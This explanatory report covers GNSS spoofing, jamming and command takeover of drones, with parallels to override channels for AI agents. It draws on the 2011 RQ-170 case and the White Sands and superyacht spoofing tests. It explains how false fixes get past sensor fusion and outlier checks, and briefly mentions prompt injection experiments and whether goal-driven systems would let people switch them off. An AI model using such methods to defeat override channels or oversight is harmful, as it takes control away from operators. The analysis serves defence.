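# Spoofing, jamming and hijacked override channels in drones and AI agents

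## How an autonomous system senses, takes orders and falls back

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person choosing each step. Examples include a drone flying a planned route and an AI agent, which is an AI model that acts through software tools or a physical body over many steps. Both depend on readings of their surroundings and on orders from the people responsible for them. Someone who controls the readings or the orders can control the system, often from a distance and without breaking anything.

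Electronic warfare is the military term for using radio signals to block, deceive or locate an opponent's systems. The best-known early case is Iran's capture of a US RQ-170 surveillance drone in 2011, though the method is still disputed. Both sides in the war in Ukraine now rely on electronic warfare. The experience with drones is relevant to other autonomous systems because people usually keep some way to stop, correct or take control of them. Any such path is an override channel, and it is an obvious target for an adversary.

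### One flight, part by part

Suppose a power company sends a small four-rotor drone to photograph a power line four kilometres away. The pilot loads a route and launches the drone. The autopilot, an onboard program, then flies it while the pilot watches a map on a tablet and can step in.

The autopilot needs to know the drone's position, which it can get most directly from satellite navigation (GNSS). A receiver times radio signals from several satellites and computes its position from the delays. GPS is the American system; Europe, Russia and China run their own. The satellites orbit about 20,000 km up, so their signals are weak when they arrive. *Deep Sequence-to-Sequence Models for GNSS Spoofing Detection* (2025) says this weakness makes the signals susceptible to interference.

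Inertial navigation needs no outside signal. ArduPilot's *Extended Kalman Filter Navigation Overview and Tuning*, a manual page for an open-source autopilot, describes the steps. The software adds up turning rates from the gyroscopes to get the drone's orientation, which it uses to convert the measured accelerations into north, east and down components. It corrects these for gravity, then adds them up to get velocity, and adds up velocity to get position.

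Each of those sums carries earlier errors forward. If an accelerometer has a constant error of 0.1 metres per second squared, the position error after t seconds is half of 0.1 times t squared, which is 5 m after ten seconds and 180 m after a minute. ArduPilot allows only a few seconds on its own sensors before the errors grow too large. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026) puts the limit for small drones at seconds to minutes, depending on sensor quality. According to the same survey, most small commercial drones either navigate by GPS alone or lack the sensors to fly for long without it. The drone at the power line therefore depends almost entirely on satellite navigation.

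Orders travel over the command link, which may run by radio, satellite, mobile network or cable. The *Pilot/Controller Glossary* (2026) from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) divides the link into an uplink, which carries instructions to the aircraft, and a downlink, which carries the aircraft's status back to the pilot. If the uplink fails, the pilot can't send instructions. Losing the downlink can be just as disabling, because the pilot no longer has a good basis for deciding which instructions to send.

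### Why a confident false reading wins

The autopilot rarely relies on one sensor. It predicts the drone's position from the motion sensors, compares the prediction with each satellite fix, and moves its estimate part of the way towards the fix. Engineers call this sensor fusion. How far the estimate moves depends on the error the software assumes for each source.

A simplified case in one dimension shows the consequence. Inertial navigation puts the drone at 0 m along its route, with a typical error of 50 m. (An accelerometer as poor as the one above would get there in about half a minute.) A false satellite fix puts it at 100 m, with a stated error of 5 m. The standard method weights each reading by the inverse square of its error:

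position = (0/50² + 100/5²) ÷ (1/50² + 1/5²) = 4 ÷ 0.0404 ≈ 99 m

The autopilot gives the satellite fix a hundred times the weight of the inertial estimate, so the drone's computed position is almost exactly the false one the adversary supplied. The computed error of the combined estimate also falls, to just under 5 m, even though the position is wrong.

The formula is working as designed. It suits genuine signals with random errors, but it has no term for the possibility that someone faked the signal. The false fix is therefore reported as highly accurate, though it has none of what navigation engineers call integrity. *PNT Terms & Definitions* (2025), a word list from the RNT Foundation, which campaigns for more robust positioning and timing, defines accuracy as how closely a position matches the true one. It defines integrity as how far a user can trust the information, including whether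 a warning comes in time when the system is unfit for use.

Autopilots screen for outliers. ArduPilot describes a filter that rejects a reading if it is more than a set number of standard deviations, such as three, from the prediction. (The developers have since removed that version, but they built the later ones on it.) In the case above, the gap is 100 m and the two errors together come to about 50 m, so the false fix is two standard deviations from the prediction and passes. If the inertial estimate had been accurate to 5 m, the same fix would have been fourteen standard deviations away, and the filter would have rejected it. Good motion sensors therefore make a false position easier to catch, as well as keeping a drone flying through an outage. A stricter threshold would also catch more false fixes, but it would reject more good readings.

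Designers choose how much an autopilot relies on satellite navigation. By default, PX4, another open-source autopilot, treats it as generally reliable and likely to come back after a fault. A stricter setting allows for losing it indefinitely and keeps using other estimates for longer.

More sensors also help. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for Advanced Air Mobility* (2026), which covers electric air taxis, lists inertial, laser and camera navigation as ways to cross-check satellite fixes. The benefit depends on the sources failing separately. The RNT Foundation list uses "common mode" for sources that look independent but share a dependence that exposes them to the same threat. For example, two GPS receivers on the same drone guard against one receiver breaking, but both may well report the same false position.

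### When the link drops

When the drone passes behind a hill and the command link fails, it follows its lost-link procedure, the behaviour that the operator or manufacturer set in advance. Under the FAA glossary's definitions, a lost link leads to a predictable or planned manoeuvre, while an aircraft that is out of the pilot's control and makes no such manoeuvre is a "flyaway". The FAA's *UAS Lost Link* (2016), a notice to air traffic controllers, ties the procedure to the flight plan on board and provides a transponder code for signalling the lost link. Controllers can then look up what the aircraft is going to do.

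PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* describes how a small drone can respond to failures. For most failures, the drone first holds its position for a set time so that the user can notice and override the next action. It may then return to its launch point, land where it is, stop its motors, or terminate the flight in another way, such as by parachute. The owner can also set it to ignore the failure. When two failures call for different actions, the software takes the more severe one.

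These fallbacks depend on the navigation system, because returning home requires a valid position. Without one, PX4 tries to land, and if it has no position estimate at all, it descends. Interference with navigation signals, which are separate from the control link, can therefore make a lost-link procedure go wrong.

A safe state is the condition a system should fall back to when it cannot trust its inputs or its orders. A lift can simply stop, but a drone in the air has no equivalent. PX4 supports a kill switch that cuts every motor at once, and according to the manual, a flying vehicle will then start to fall. The motors restart if the pilot reverses the switch within five seconds. No fallback setting chosen before takeoff is right for every point on the route, since landing on the spot is fine over a field but dangerous over a motorway.

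An opponent can exploit a predictable fallback. Laichter and Moroziuk (2026), in *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*, quote a Ukrainian officer whose unit interferes with drones' signals. He says some drones fly on, while others turn back towards the last place where they had a stable connection and come forward again when the interference stops. He says his unit can keep a drone of the second kind circling until its fuel runs out by switching the interference on and off.

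### Jamming, spoofing and command takeover

People who deal with these events don't share a vocabulary. ACI's *Airport GPS Disruption Best Practices* attributes this to different groups classifying the same event as radio interference, a cyber-attack, or a disruption of positioning and timing. Three terms therefore need fixed meanings.

Jamming drowns a signal in noise so that the receiver cannot use it. Under the FAA's definition for satellite navigation, jamming emissions stop a receiver from picking up and tracking the real signals, without mimicking them. An adversary can also jam a command link. In both cases the machine loses information, but it can often detect the loss and switch to another mode.

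Spoofing is sending a false signal that the receiver accepts as genuine. According to the FAA glossary, the effects may begin at once or after a delay, and may outlast the false signal. A spoofed receiver keeps reporting a position, so a failsafe that responds only to a lost position will not activate.

Command takeover is getting a machine to accept orders from someone who is not its operator. Laichter and Moroziuk understandably call this spoofing as well, in a passage where the officer describes sending drones false commands while posing as the original operator, but using the same word obscures a difference that matters for defence. A drone with a spoofed position still obeys its owner but flies the route in the wrong place, whereas a drone under command takeover may have its position exactly right and be flying somebody else's route. Better navigation therefore doesn't prevent command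 takeover. The relevant defence is authentication, a check that a signal or order comes from the source it claims.

Jamming and spoofing can be hard to tell apart in flight. *GPS Jamming and GPS Spoofing* (2026), by the aircraft electronics maker Garmin, explains that a spoofer who only partly captures a receiver produces effects much like jamming. Full capture without detection gives misleading guidance for as long as the false signals last. AVweb's *FAA Updates GNSS Interference Guide Months After First Release* lists indirect signs for pilots to watch for: clock shifts, positions that disagree, and false terrain warnings. A report that a drone "was jammed" may therefore mean only that its satellite navigation stopped working near an enemy.

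### Four ways an override channel can fail

In the power line example, the pilot sees the drone drifting towards a road and orders it to land. That order can fail in four ways. These categories were made for this report and have no official standing.

*The order is blocked.* The pilot sends a command, but jamming, a hill or a dead controller battery keeps it from reaching the drone. The outcome then depends on the lost-link procedure. Blocking takes the least skill of the four, because the adversary doesn't need to know what a valid order looks like.

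An adversary who does know can also *forge the order*. The drone receives "land here" or "carry on" from a stranger and treats it as the pilot's. Obeying a stop command promptly is a safety feature, but it also makes a fake command more useful to an adversary. Authentication directly addresses forgery but may worsen the previous failure, because a strict check can also reject a genuine order that arrives damaged or late.

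*Someone else gains the authority to give the order.* Suppose a thief has the pilot's password for the company's fleet software. Every command the thief sends comes from a valid account and passes every check. Flawless authentication would stop a forged order but not this one, because it confirms which account sent the order and cannot establish whether the right person was using it. The remedies involve changing how an organisation hands out, shares and withdraws control.

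In the last failure, the channel works and the order is genuine and authorised, but the person giving it has been shown a false picture. The drone reports its spoofed position over the downlink, the tablet shows it safely over a field, and the pilot either sees no reason to intervene or intervenes wrongly. Keeping a human in charge offers little protection, because the human is relying on the same corrupted readings as the machine. Repeated false alarms do harm more gradually, since a pilot who has learned to ignore warnings may ignore a true one. The RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* (2026), drawing on an FAA guide, lists mistrust of flight deck systems and delayed or inaccurate responses to alerts among the effects of interference on pilots.

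One incident can involve several of these failures, and they need different fixes. For example, encryption does not help a pilot who is looking at a false map.

### What each kind of evidence can show

The public record on all this is uneven, and the sources differ in what they are able to prove.

Case reports, which describe single events, can establish that something happened outside a laboratory but are much weaker evidence of why. *Deep Sequence-to-Sequence Models for GNSS Spoofing Detection* states as fact that Iran landed the US drone in 2011 with false satellite signals, and its footnote cites a web page listing top spoofing events. After enough citations of that sort, a disputed claim can come to look settled. Even careful investigators often cannot isolate a cause. *GNSS Interference*, from the pilot-training company FlightSafety, describes the fatal crash of a small aircraft on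 approach to Ruidoso, New Mexico, on 14 May 2026. The US military was jamming GPS in the area at the time, and the investigators' preliminary report does not establish how far the jamming contributed to the crash.

Controlled tests are the best way to establish causes, because the researchers know where the vehicle really is and can turn the interference off to see whether the effect goes away. They also choose the target, distance and equipment, usually with the owner's permission. A successful test therefore proves that an attack is possible under those conditions, but it can't be used to estimate how often anyone manages it against an unwilling target.

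Wartime claims are based on using the methods against real opposition, which no test range reproduces, but they come from people fighting the war. Laichter and Moroziuk interviewed an officer under the call sign "Secret", whose evidence that his system works is his own unit's maps of Russian flight paths before and after it was switched on. He may well be right, but outsiders cannot check, and his unit has reasons both to advertise its successes and to conceal how it achieves them.

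The FAA's slide deck *GPS Interference* (2024) reports that 209 airlines recorded about 150,000 losses of GPS in about 5 million flights between June 2022 and June 2023, or roughly three per hundred flights. A count like this can reveal a trend that no single crew would notice, but it doesn't identify who caused a loss or whether it was deliberate. It may also miss the most dangerous cases, because a receiver that accepts a false signal without detecting it may record no loss.

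The closest equivalent of a flight test for an AI agent is a prompt injection experiment, in which researchers plant false instructions in what the agent reads and count how often it follows them. Others can try to reproduce the resulting rate, but it applies only to one version of one model, tested with particular tools and attacks. A low rate against a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence that the agent would resist an attacker who keeps adapting.

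Theory shows what follows from stated assumptions, such as whether a system built to pursue a goal has any incentive to let people switch it off. It can expose a flaw before anyone builds the system, but other kinds of evidence are needed to establish whether real machines meet the assumptions. The 99 m calculation, for example, proves that a false reading with a small stated error dominates the combined estimate when readings are weighted by their stated errors. It does not show how many drones in service have a check that would catch the false reading.

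## Case reports of captured drones: the RQ-170 and others

In early December 2011 the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) lost control of an RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealth surveillance drone made by Lockheed Martin, and the aircraft ended up in Iran. Nobody seriously disputes that now, but people still disagree about whether Iran steered it there. There is little public evidence on that question, given how famous the case is.

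### How the story came out

Iran announced on 4 December that it had brought down the drone in the east of the country. The Bangor Daily News (2011) cited a report by al-Alam, an Arabic-language Iranian state television channel, that the aircraft had come down "with little damage" and that the armed forces had it. State television had only stock pictures for the first few hours. On 8 December it broadcast film of an almost intact airframe. AIN (2011), an aviation news service, noted that Tehran had claimed more than a dozen American drones over the previous few years but had never before produced evidence.

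American officials disclosed details about the drone gradually. On 4 December ISAF (2011), the NATO-led force in Afghanistan, said the Iranians might be referring to an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft that had been flying over western Afghanistan late the previous week when its operators lost control. The statement did not identify the operators, as the Los Angeles Times' *Drone that crashed in Iran may give away U.S. secrets* noted. Two days later Martinez (2011), in *U.S. Drone on CIA Mission Before Crashing Into Iran*, cited unnamed officials who said the drone had been on a CIA mission. Shane and Sanger (2011), in *Drone Crash in Iran Reveals Secret U.S. Surveillance Effort*, then linked it to intelligence gathering on Iran's suspected nuclear sites.

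On 8 December a Pentagon spokesman would say only that the military had not recovered "the drone that we believe is missing". Defence and intelligence officials were unofficially telling reporters that Iran had it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lost and Found?*. President Obama acknowledged this on 12 December when he asked Iran to return the drone.

*Story Change*, an article on the news site Antiwar.com, reports that military officials excused the shifting account of the mission by telling CNN that the military "did not have a good understanding of what was going on". That may be true, but a government covering for a spy flight also has reason to mislead people, so its later denials of an Iranian attack deserve less weight. They still deserve some, because officials who hid the mission could have been right that the drone malfunctioned.

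According to the same article, Iran also changed its account, first claiming to have shot the drone down and later saying it had used a false GPS signal. But AIN found that the Iranian news agency Fars credited the military's electronic warfare unit within days of the first announcement, so the change was less clear-cut than the article suggests. Sources also disagree on the date of the loss. ISAF's statement puts it a few days before 4 December, whereas The Aviationist (2026), a military aviation site, dates the crash to 5 December, the day after Iran announced that it had the drone.

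### The engineer's account

On 15 December, The Christian Science Monitor published a detailed account, *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*. Scott Peterson and an Iranian colleague who writes under a pen name had interviewed an engineer inside Iran, whom they did not name for his safety. He said Iranian specialists jammed the drone's communications, which forced it onto autopilot. He said they then fed it false GPS positions, so that it landed in Iran while its navigation system placed it at its home base in Afghanistan.

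The drone landed at Kashmar, about 225 km inside Iran. The engineer said that Kashmar and the drone's home base are at almost the same altitude, but that a discrepancy of a few metres damaged the drone's underbelly as it landed. He said this was why anti-American banners hid the undercarriage on television.

He said the Iranians jammed the command link and then spoofed the navigation, so that the drone landed where they wanted "without having to crack the remote-control signals and communications". If he was right, stronger authentication of American orders would not have saved the aircraft, because nobody forged an order. Iran would have let the drone follow its own lost-link procedure and changed only where it landed.

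He is not an ideal witness, because he worked for one of many teams studying the captured drone and may not have helped bring it down. David Cenciotti, who founded The Aviationist, also found it strange that a proud insider would publish a method his side might want to use again. In The Aviationist's *Infographic* (2011), Cenciotti suggested that the method might not be secret, since US Air Force documents had already described the weaknesses.

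### Testing it step by step

The drone was designed to evade radar, which would have made it hard for Iran to find. The engineer said Iran had been watching American drones since 2007 and had stepped up this work in 2009. Cenciotti suggested that Iran might instead have intensified its jamming around uranium enrichment sites, which could disrupt a drone Iran had not detected.

That would be enough for jamming, but spoofing is more demanding. UAS Vision's *Experts Rubbish Iran's RQ-170 GPS Hi-jacking Claim*, a reprint from the technology site The Register, cites experiments by researchers at ETH Zurich and the University of California, Irvine. They found that an attacker had to know the distance to the target to within 22.5 metres, or the target's receiver would lose its lock on the signals. The Monitor seems to cite the same paper in Iran's favour, as proof that researchers had set out what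 a "seamless takeover" of a military receiver required. Both readings are fair, because the list of requirements shows that a takeover is possible and also how hard it is.

Next, Iran had to break the command link. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported in December 2011 that current and former defence officials thought this unlikely, because the flight controls were highly encrypted and used a direct uplink to an American satellite. Encryption keeps an adversary from reading or forging orders, but it doesn't stop noise from drowning out the signal. The satellite uplink is a better objection, since the drone's antenna presumably pointed upwards and a jammer on the ground would have been underneath it. Even so, some sceptics accept this step, including Cenciotti, who thought that jamming had cut the link.

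The drone's behaviour after that depended on a lost-link procedure that the US has not published. Loren Thompson, a defence analyst who also consulted for Lockheed, told reporters that the RQ-170 would fly itself back to its departure base. US officials took its failure to return as a sign of malfunction, and an industry executive agreed that it suggested a "catastrophic" one. But a drone with a falsified position would also fail to return, so its absence doesn't show whether the cause was a fault or an attack.

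The Aviationist described a different procedure, in which the aircraft circles until the link returns or the fuel runs out. The two descriptions are compatible if the drone flies home and then circles there. The engineer's story requires the drone to land by itself, which it doesn't do in either description.

The navigation system is the hardest obstacle. For the drone to land at Kashmar while computing that it was at its base, its computed position had to be wrong by the full distance between the two. Kashmar is about 225 km from the Afghan border, so any base in Afghanistan is farther away. Suppose the RQ-170 had an outlier check like the one ArduPilot describes, with a limit of three standard deviations. A sudden jump of 225 km would pass only if the drone's own estimate was already uncertain by about 75 km. The Monitor quotes a Los Alamos National Laboratory report on a subtler attack,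 in which the false position starts at the true one and gradually moves away. This avoids a sudden jump, but the navigation system would still have to reconcile its motion-sensor readings with an error that grows to hundreds of kilometres.

American aeronautical engineers argued that GPS spoofing would not have worked on the RQ-170. They said that GPS was not its primary sensor and that it took its flight path from inertial navigation, as Predator and Reaper drones and Tomahawk missiles do. This is a strong objection but not a decisive one, because the aircraft could still have used GPS as a secondary source. The effect of spoofing would then depend on how much weight the software gave satellite fixes when they disagreed with the inertial estimate, which is not public.

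Military GPS is also encrypted, which makes it extremely difficult to fake. Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012), in *Drone Hack*, called the Iranian claims "highly questionable" because the drone should have been using military signals. They had themselves misled a civilian drone with false civil GPS signals at White Sands in June 2012. They also noted that some experts had conjectured that the Americans might have programmed the drone to fall back on civil GPS when it lost the military signals. If so, Iran could have jammed the military signals and faked the civil ones.

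Robert Densmore, a former US Navy electronic warfare specialist, was more willing to believe the claim. He told The Christian Science Monitor that even modern military GPS is very susceptible to manipulation and that sending a drone off course this way was "certainly possible", though he wouldn't call it easy. The Register's sceptical article overlooks the best argument for doubting the claim, which is that military GPS signals are encrypted. It states that the satellite signals have no encryption, but that is true only of civil GPS.

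The landing is probably the weakest part of the story. Cenciotti pointed out that a local ground crew normally lands these aircraft by direct radio, because the delay over a satellite link is too long for the final seconds. In The Aviationist's *Captured U.S. stealthy drone was hijacked exploiting GPS vulnerability* (2011), he listed what an automatic landing needs besides the right altitude, including the runway's heading and a path clear of obstacles, so matching the home base's altitude would not be enough. The damage to the underbelly fits the engineer's story, but it also fits any landing without working wheels, and the banners kept viewers from seeing whether the wheels were down.

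The account requires all five steps to be true, so each one adds to the doubt. If each had a 70 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, the whole account would have a chance of about 17 per cent (0.7 to the fifth power). The 70 per cent is only an illustration, and the steps are not really independent, since a team good enough to manage one is more likely to manage the next.

### What speaks for Iran

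The best evidence for Iran's account is the condition of the aircraft. Analysts had expected a crashed RQ-170 to be "a pile of wreckage", as one put it in The Christian Science Monitor's *How valuable is downed US drone to Iran?*, but the aircraft shown on television was largely intact, with a dent in its left wing. Dan Goure of the Lexington Institute, a defence think tank, concluded that either an electronic attack had brought it down or there had been "a glitch in the command-and-control system". His second explanation is roughly the American position, though people often quote him in support of the hijacking.

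Other explanations for the intact airframe are less flattering to Iran. Some US officials, also anonymous, said that the drone had broken into three pieces and that Iran had put it back together and painted over the damage. Outsiders have not been able to inspect the wreck. The Register's article suggested a flat spin, in which an aircraft drops belly first and may survive fairly well, or a lucky descent into desert instead of mountains. Cenciotti wondered whether there was a parachute behind a hatch on the drone's back, but said this was speculation.

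Iran had also claimed the ability before the capture. In September 2011 General Moharam Gholizadeh, a senior electronic warfare officer in the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), told Fars of a project "one step ahead of jamming" that could redirect a GPS-guided missile to a destination of Iran's choosing. The timing helps Iran's case, because Iran can't have invented the claim afterwards to take credit for a lucky find. But Gholizadeh was talking about missiles and offered no demonstration, and armed forces often announce abilities they don't have.

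A second Iranian account surfaced years later. In April 2016 an Iranian hacker group called Parastoo invited journalists to ask about the drone, and the American journalist Shane Harris wrote to the group. The man who replied offered to explain the capture and later identified himself as Mohammad Hossein Tajik, an Iranian intelligence officer. Harris described the exchange in The Atlantic's *The Mystery of Mohammad Tajik* (2026). According to Ynetnews' summary of that article, *Inside the fatal double life of an Iranian cyber spy*, Tajik said his team had intercepted the drone's communications with help from Chinese advisers and forced it to land.

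Tajik's account fits badly with the engineer's. The engineer had said that Iran did not need to get into the drone's communications, but Tajik said that Iran captured it by doing so. Both insiders say Iran succeeded, but since they disagree about the method, their accounts together are not evidence for spoofing. Tajik was also a difficult source. He admitted to Harris that the drone was a hook, and Iran International's *Iranian spy who worked for CIA allegedly killed by father* (2025) relays Harris's finding that the CIA had dropped him as an informant because he ignored instructions and was at times paranoid.

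### Which explanations remain

The only settled facts are that the CIA was flying an RQ-170, its operators lost control, and the aircraft came down near Kashmar intact enough for Iran to display. At least five explanations fit these facts.

| Explanation | In its favour | Still to explain |
|---|---|---|
| The drone malfunctioned and Iran played no part | The type was fairly new, and US officials said so from the start | The good condition of the airframe |
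| Iran jammed the link, and the drone flew on until its fuel ran out | It needs no spoofing | Why the drone stayed over Iran, and how it came down so gently |
| Iran jammed the link and drew the drone off course with false positions, and the fuel ran out | It accounts for the location | How false positions got past inertial navigation and encrypted GPS |
| Iran did all that and the drone landed itself, as the engineer said | It accounts for the location and the damaged underbelly | The same, plus the automatic landing |
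| Iran took over the command link | It would allow a controlled landing | How Iran beat the encryption, and why the engineer denied it |

The first two explanations require the fewest assumptions. Stephen Trimble, an analyst for the aviation site Flight Global, took the jamming theory seriously but told Fox News in *Iran Hijacked Spy Drone With GPS Hack?* (2011) that the drone might just as well have run out of fuel and malfunctioned without any Iranian help. In the same article, a senior US official called the hijacking claim "ludicrous". That is too strong, because the official gave no technical reason and no step in the engineer's story is impossible. Iran may have spoofed the drone, but the case is not proof that it did.

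No later disclosure has settled the matter. In 2013 David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, told the television series Nova that there had been "a problem with the aircraft" and that it had landed in the wrong area. His account is consistent with every row of the table. The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS, 2026) writes that the circumstances "remain not fully explained", and The Aviationist still considers both spoofing and a technical problem possible.

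Iran may hold the best evidence of how the RQ-170 came down. In February 2013 an IRGC general said that Iran had fully decoded the drone's data, and Iran released video that it said came from the aircraft's camera. A log of the drone's computed positions and the state of its command link would be far more useful, but Iran doesn't appear to have published one. Such a log would show whether the link failed before the navigation went wrong, and where the drone's software placed it when it landed.

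Iran gained a good deal from the aircraft. American officials worried enough about this to consider bombing the wreck or sending in a special operations team to destroy or retrieve it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US considered missions to destroy RQ-170 Sentinel drone lost in Iran*. In May 2014 Iran showed a copy beside the original. People familiar with the RQ-170 dismissed it as a static mock-up, but Iran went on to build a family of smaller drones based on the same design. The Aviationist identified what looked like one of the copies in an American video of an airstrike in April 2026, but noted that the target might have been a decoy. A working copy proves that Iranian engineers had an RQ-170 to study, but not how Iran got it, since they could have learned as much from one that crashed on its own.

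### Reading a link, cutting it and controlling the aircraft

The Monitor compared the RQ-170 case to an earlier embarrassment. Reports in 2009 revealed that Iran-backed militants in Iraq had been downloading live video from American Predator drones with cheap, off-the-shelf software. The video was unencrypted, and US forces found laptops holding days' worth of it. The military had reportedly known of the weakness since the Bosnia campaign of the mid-1990s. Officials said that year that they were working to encrypt the feeds.

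The militants were reading the downlink, so they could watch the drone's video, which is valuable to anyone the drone might be looking for. There is no sign that they could send anything to the aircraft, and the pilots kept control of the Predators. Cutting a link leaves the aircraft to follow its lost-link procedure. To control the aircraft, an adversary must either get it to accept forged commands, as the Ukrainian officer whom Laichter and Moroziuk interviewed says his unit does, or mislead its navigation, as the Iranian engineer described. Being able to read or cut a link is therefore weak evidence that an adversary can control the aircraft. In *Iran Hijacked U.S. Drone?*, the Harvard law professor Goldsmith (2011) doubted the engineer's story but thought it exposed a real dependence, because American drones had rarely faced an opponent with strong cyber capabilities.

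On 4 December 2012, a year to the day after the RQ-170 announcement, Iran said it had captured a ScanEagle, a small American surveillance drone, over the Persian Gulf. The US Navy replied that none of its ScanEagles was missing, but the aircraft could have belonged to another operator in the region. Within two weeks Iran claimed to have captured three and said it was already mass-producing a copy. In September 2013 it unveiled the Yasir, which closely resembles the ScanEagle apart from its tail.

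The resemblance is decent evidence that Iran had obtained at least one ScanEagle, but it doesn't show how. A ScanEagle whose engine failed and that washed ashore would look much the same on display as one that Iranian operators had steered down.

Similar claims became more common during the war of 2026. In March the IRGC said it had "taken control" of an armed Israeli Hermes 900, but in the same statement it said an air defence system had brought the drone down, according to Shafaq News' *IRGC seized Hermes 900 drone, army reports 35 destroyed since war began* (2026). "Control" here may mean only that Iranian forces had the aircraft afterwards.

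In a more specific claim on 16 November, the IRGC Navy said it had disrupted the controls of an American MQM-170, taken over its flight guidance and landed it intact south of Qeshm Island (Bahtic, 2026, *Iran claims capture of US MQM-170 drone near Strait of Hormuz*). According to the IRGC, it was the fourth MQM-170 and the eighth drone overall that its forces had captured intact in the area. On 6 December, PressTV put the count at ten in *Iran captures 10th US drone in Strait of Hormuz using electronic warfare* (2026).

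One intact drone could be the result of a lucky malfunction, but ten, if there really were ten, would be very hard to explain that way. However, both the count and the description of the method come from the IRGC. The MQM-170's manufacturer sells it as a low-cost aerial target, though it can carry other equipment. Taking over several of them would be a real feat of electronic warfare, but it would be little evidence that Iran could have done the same in 2011 to a stealth aircraft with an encrypted satellite link.

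## Controlled tests on navigation, cameras and other sensors

In June 2012, a University of Texas at Austin group led by Todd Humphreys used false satellite signals to send its own drone towards the ground at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Researchers have since run tests on a ship, on the cameras in ordinary cars and on lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses.

### The helicopter drone at White Sands

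Humphreys's students had worked mostly on GPS-based timing until the loss of the RQ-170 drew their attention to drones. According to WNCG's *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs* (2012), an account by the university's wireless research group, the US Department of Homeland Security was about to let outside researchers use White Sands to test remedies for the weaknesses of civil GPS. The Texas team proposed hijacking a drone there, and the department then gave the invitation that Shepard and colleagues mention, provided that the team brought its own people and equipment, including the drone. Officials had to move football practice so that the team could rehearse in the stadium.

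The target was a Hornet Mini, a helicopter drone about 1.5 m long that cost some $80,000 and was a type police forces used. The team flew it as sold. Its autopilot combined satellite fixes with readings from an altimeter, a magnetometer and motion sensors, much like that of the drone at the power line.

On 19 June the drone's ground controller ordered it to hover about 18 m above the desert, roughly 620 m from the team's transmitter. The false signals took over the receiver and made the drone appear to be rising, so the autopilot made it descend. At about 3 m a safety pilot took manual control and prevented a crash, as Humphreys told a U.S. House of Representatives hearing the following month.

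The false GPS signals distorted the drone's estimate of its height, even though they couldn't affect its altimeter and its software ignored the height that GPS reported. The software used the vertical speed from GPS to predict the height between altimeter readings, so the false speed distorted those predictions.

Some invented numbers show how a working altimeter can lose this contest. Suppose GPS falsely reports a climb of 2 m/s, so that the software adds 2 m to its estimate every second, and suppose each altimeter reading then closes a fifth of the gap between the estimate and the truth. The gap stops growing when the correction equals the false gain, which happens at 8 m:

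(8 + 2) × 4/5 = 8

The software then overestimates the drone's height by 8 m, although the altimeter has been accurate throughout. An autopilot set to hold 18 m would settle at 10 m.

The receiver also had its own check, which compared the satellite signals with one another and discarded any that didn't fit. The check discarded none of the false signals because they were all consistent with the same wrong position.

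Across White Sands and the rehearsals, the team achieved short-term control of the drone in all three dimensions. This proved that someone could hijack a civilian drone with false civil GPS signals, but it gave less evidence of what a hijacker could then do with the drone. Shepard and colleagues write that crashing a drone this way is easy but steering it precisely is hard.

The difficulty is that whoever sends the false signals has to steer the drone. An autopilot keeps a drone steady by measuring its position and correcting any error, but when the measurement is false, the corrections no longer hold the drone in place. Steering it requires live knowledge of its true position to within metres, a good model of how its autopilot reacts, and an estimate of where the autopilot is trying to go. The Texas team had set up the flight itself, but Humphreys said that doing this to somebody else's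 drone would imply accurate tracking by radar or lidar. The US Government Accountability Office, in a summary that the group's Radionavigation Laboratory quotes, likewise called control of the drone's altitude straightforward but a more sophisticated attack difficult and expensive.

The Iranian engineer's story requires a controlled landing, not just a crash. The White Sands test makes spoofing a drone more believable, but it does not show that spoofing can land an aircraft as well as disturb it. The test also used a hovering civilian drone with no access to encrypted military signals.

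The safety pilot's intervention succeeded because the false signals had corrupted the drone's navigation but not its command link, so the override channel still worked. The pilot also presumably had the drone in plain view. A pilot relying on the drone's reported height would have seen it holding steady or rising and had no reason to step in.

### The yacht that turned on a straight line

*Todd Humphreys' Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* (University of Texas at Austin, 2012) reports that the university planned a test on a moving drone from 10 km away. The group's best-known test of 2013 also had a moving target, but the researchers were on board as guests. The target was the *White Rose of Drachs*, a 65 m yacht worth $80 million, which was travelling from Monaco to Rhodes. *Spoofing a Superyacht at Sea* (UT Austin News, 2013) places the experiment about 30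 miles off Italy, in international waters.

The captain and crew steered along a planned line, correcting the course whenever the displayed position strayed from it. The researchers made the displayed position drift sideways, slowly enough to pass for the effect of an ocean current. Each time the crew corrected for this false drift, they moved the yacht off the planned line. The researchers later made the drift faster and then stopped it, leaving the yacht on a track parallel to the planned one and hundreds of metres away. No alarm sounded. The people on board could feel the yacht turn and see the curve in its wake, while the electronic chart showed a straight line.

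Humans were steering the ship in this experiment, but their control didn't prevent the false-picture failure. Their orders were genuine and the ship obeyed them, so the only fault was in the information they acted on. The experiment can't show whether an unsuspecting crew would have noticed the deception, because the captain and crew were cooperating with the researchers.

Bhatti and Humphreys, in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*, also tested whether software could have caught the deception. Their detector compared GPS with dead reckoning, which works out a position from heading and speed through the water. They ran it afterwards on the yacht's recorded data, assuming a constant speed because the ship's speed log was not working. The detector did not catch the slow stage until the ship was more than 200 m off course. It caught the fast stage before the error reached 700 m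 in four of the five test timings.

Dead reckoning can fail to reveal GPS spoofing because it usually relies on GPS to correct for the current. A ship's compass and speed log measure its movement through the water, but the water moves too. Navigators usually estimate the current by comparing the dead-reckoned position with GPS and attributing the difference to wind and water. They therefore mistake a slow false drift in GPS for a current, and the ship's instrument readings appear consistent with it.

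Bhatti and Humphreys also calculated how often attacks would evade the detector if it were set to give an average of one false alarm a month. If a position error becomes dangerous at 3 km, the worst attacks they considered would reach that threshold undetected about 67 per cent of the time. The figure is above 90 per cent for thresholds of 400 m or less and close to zero for thresholds of 7 km or more. The detector is therefore useful in the open ocean but nearly useless on the approach to a harbour, where an error of a few hundred metres can run a ship aground.

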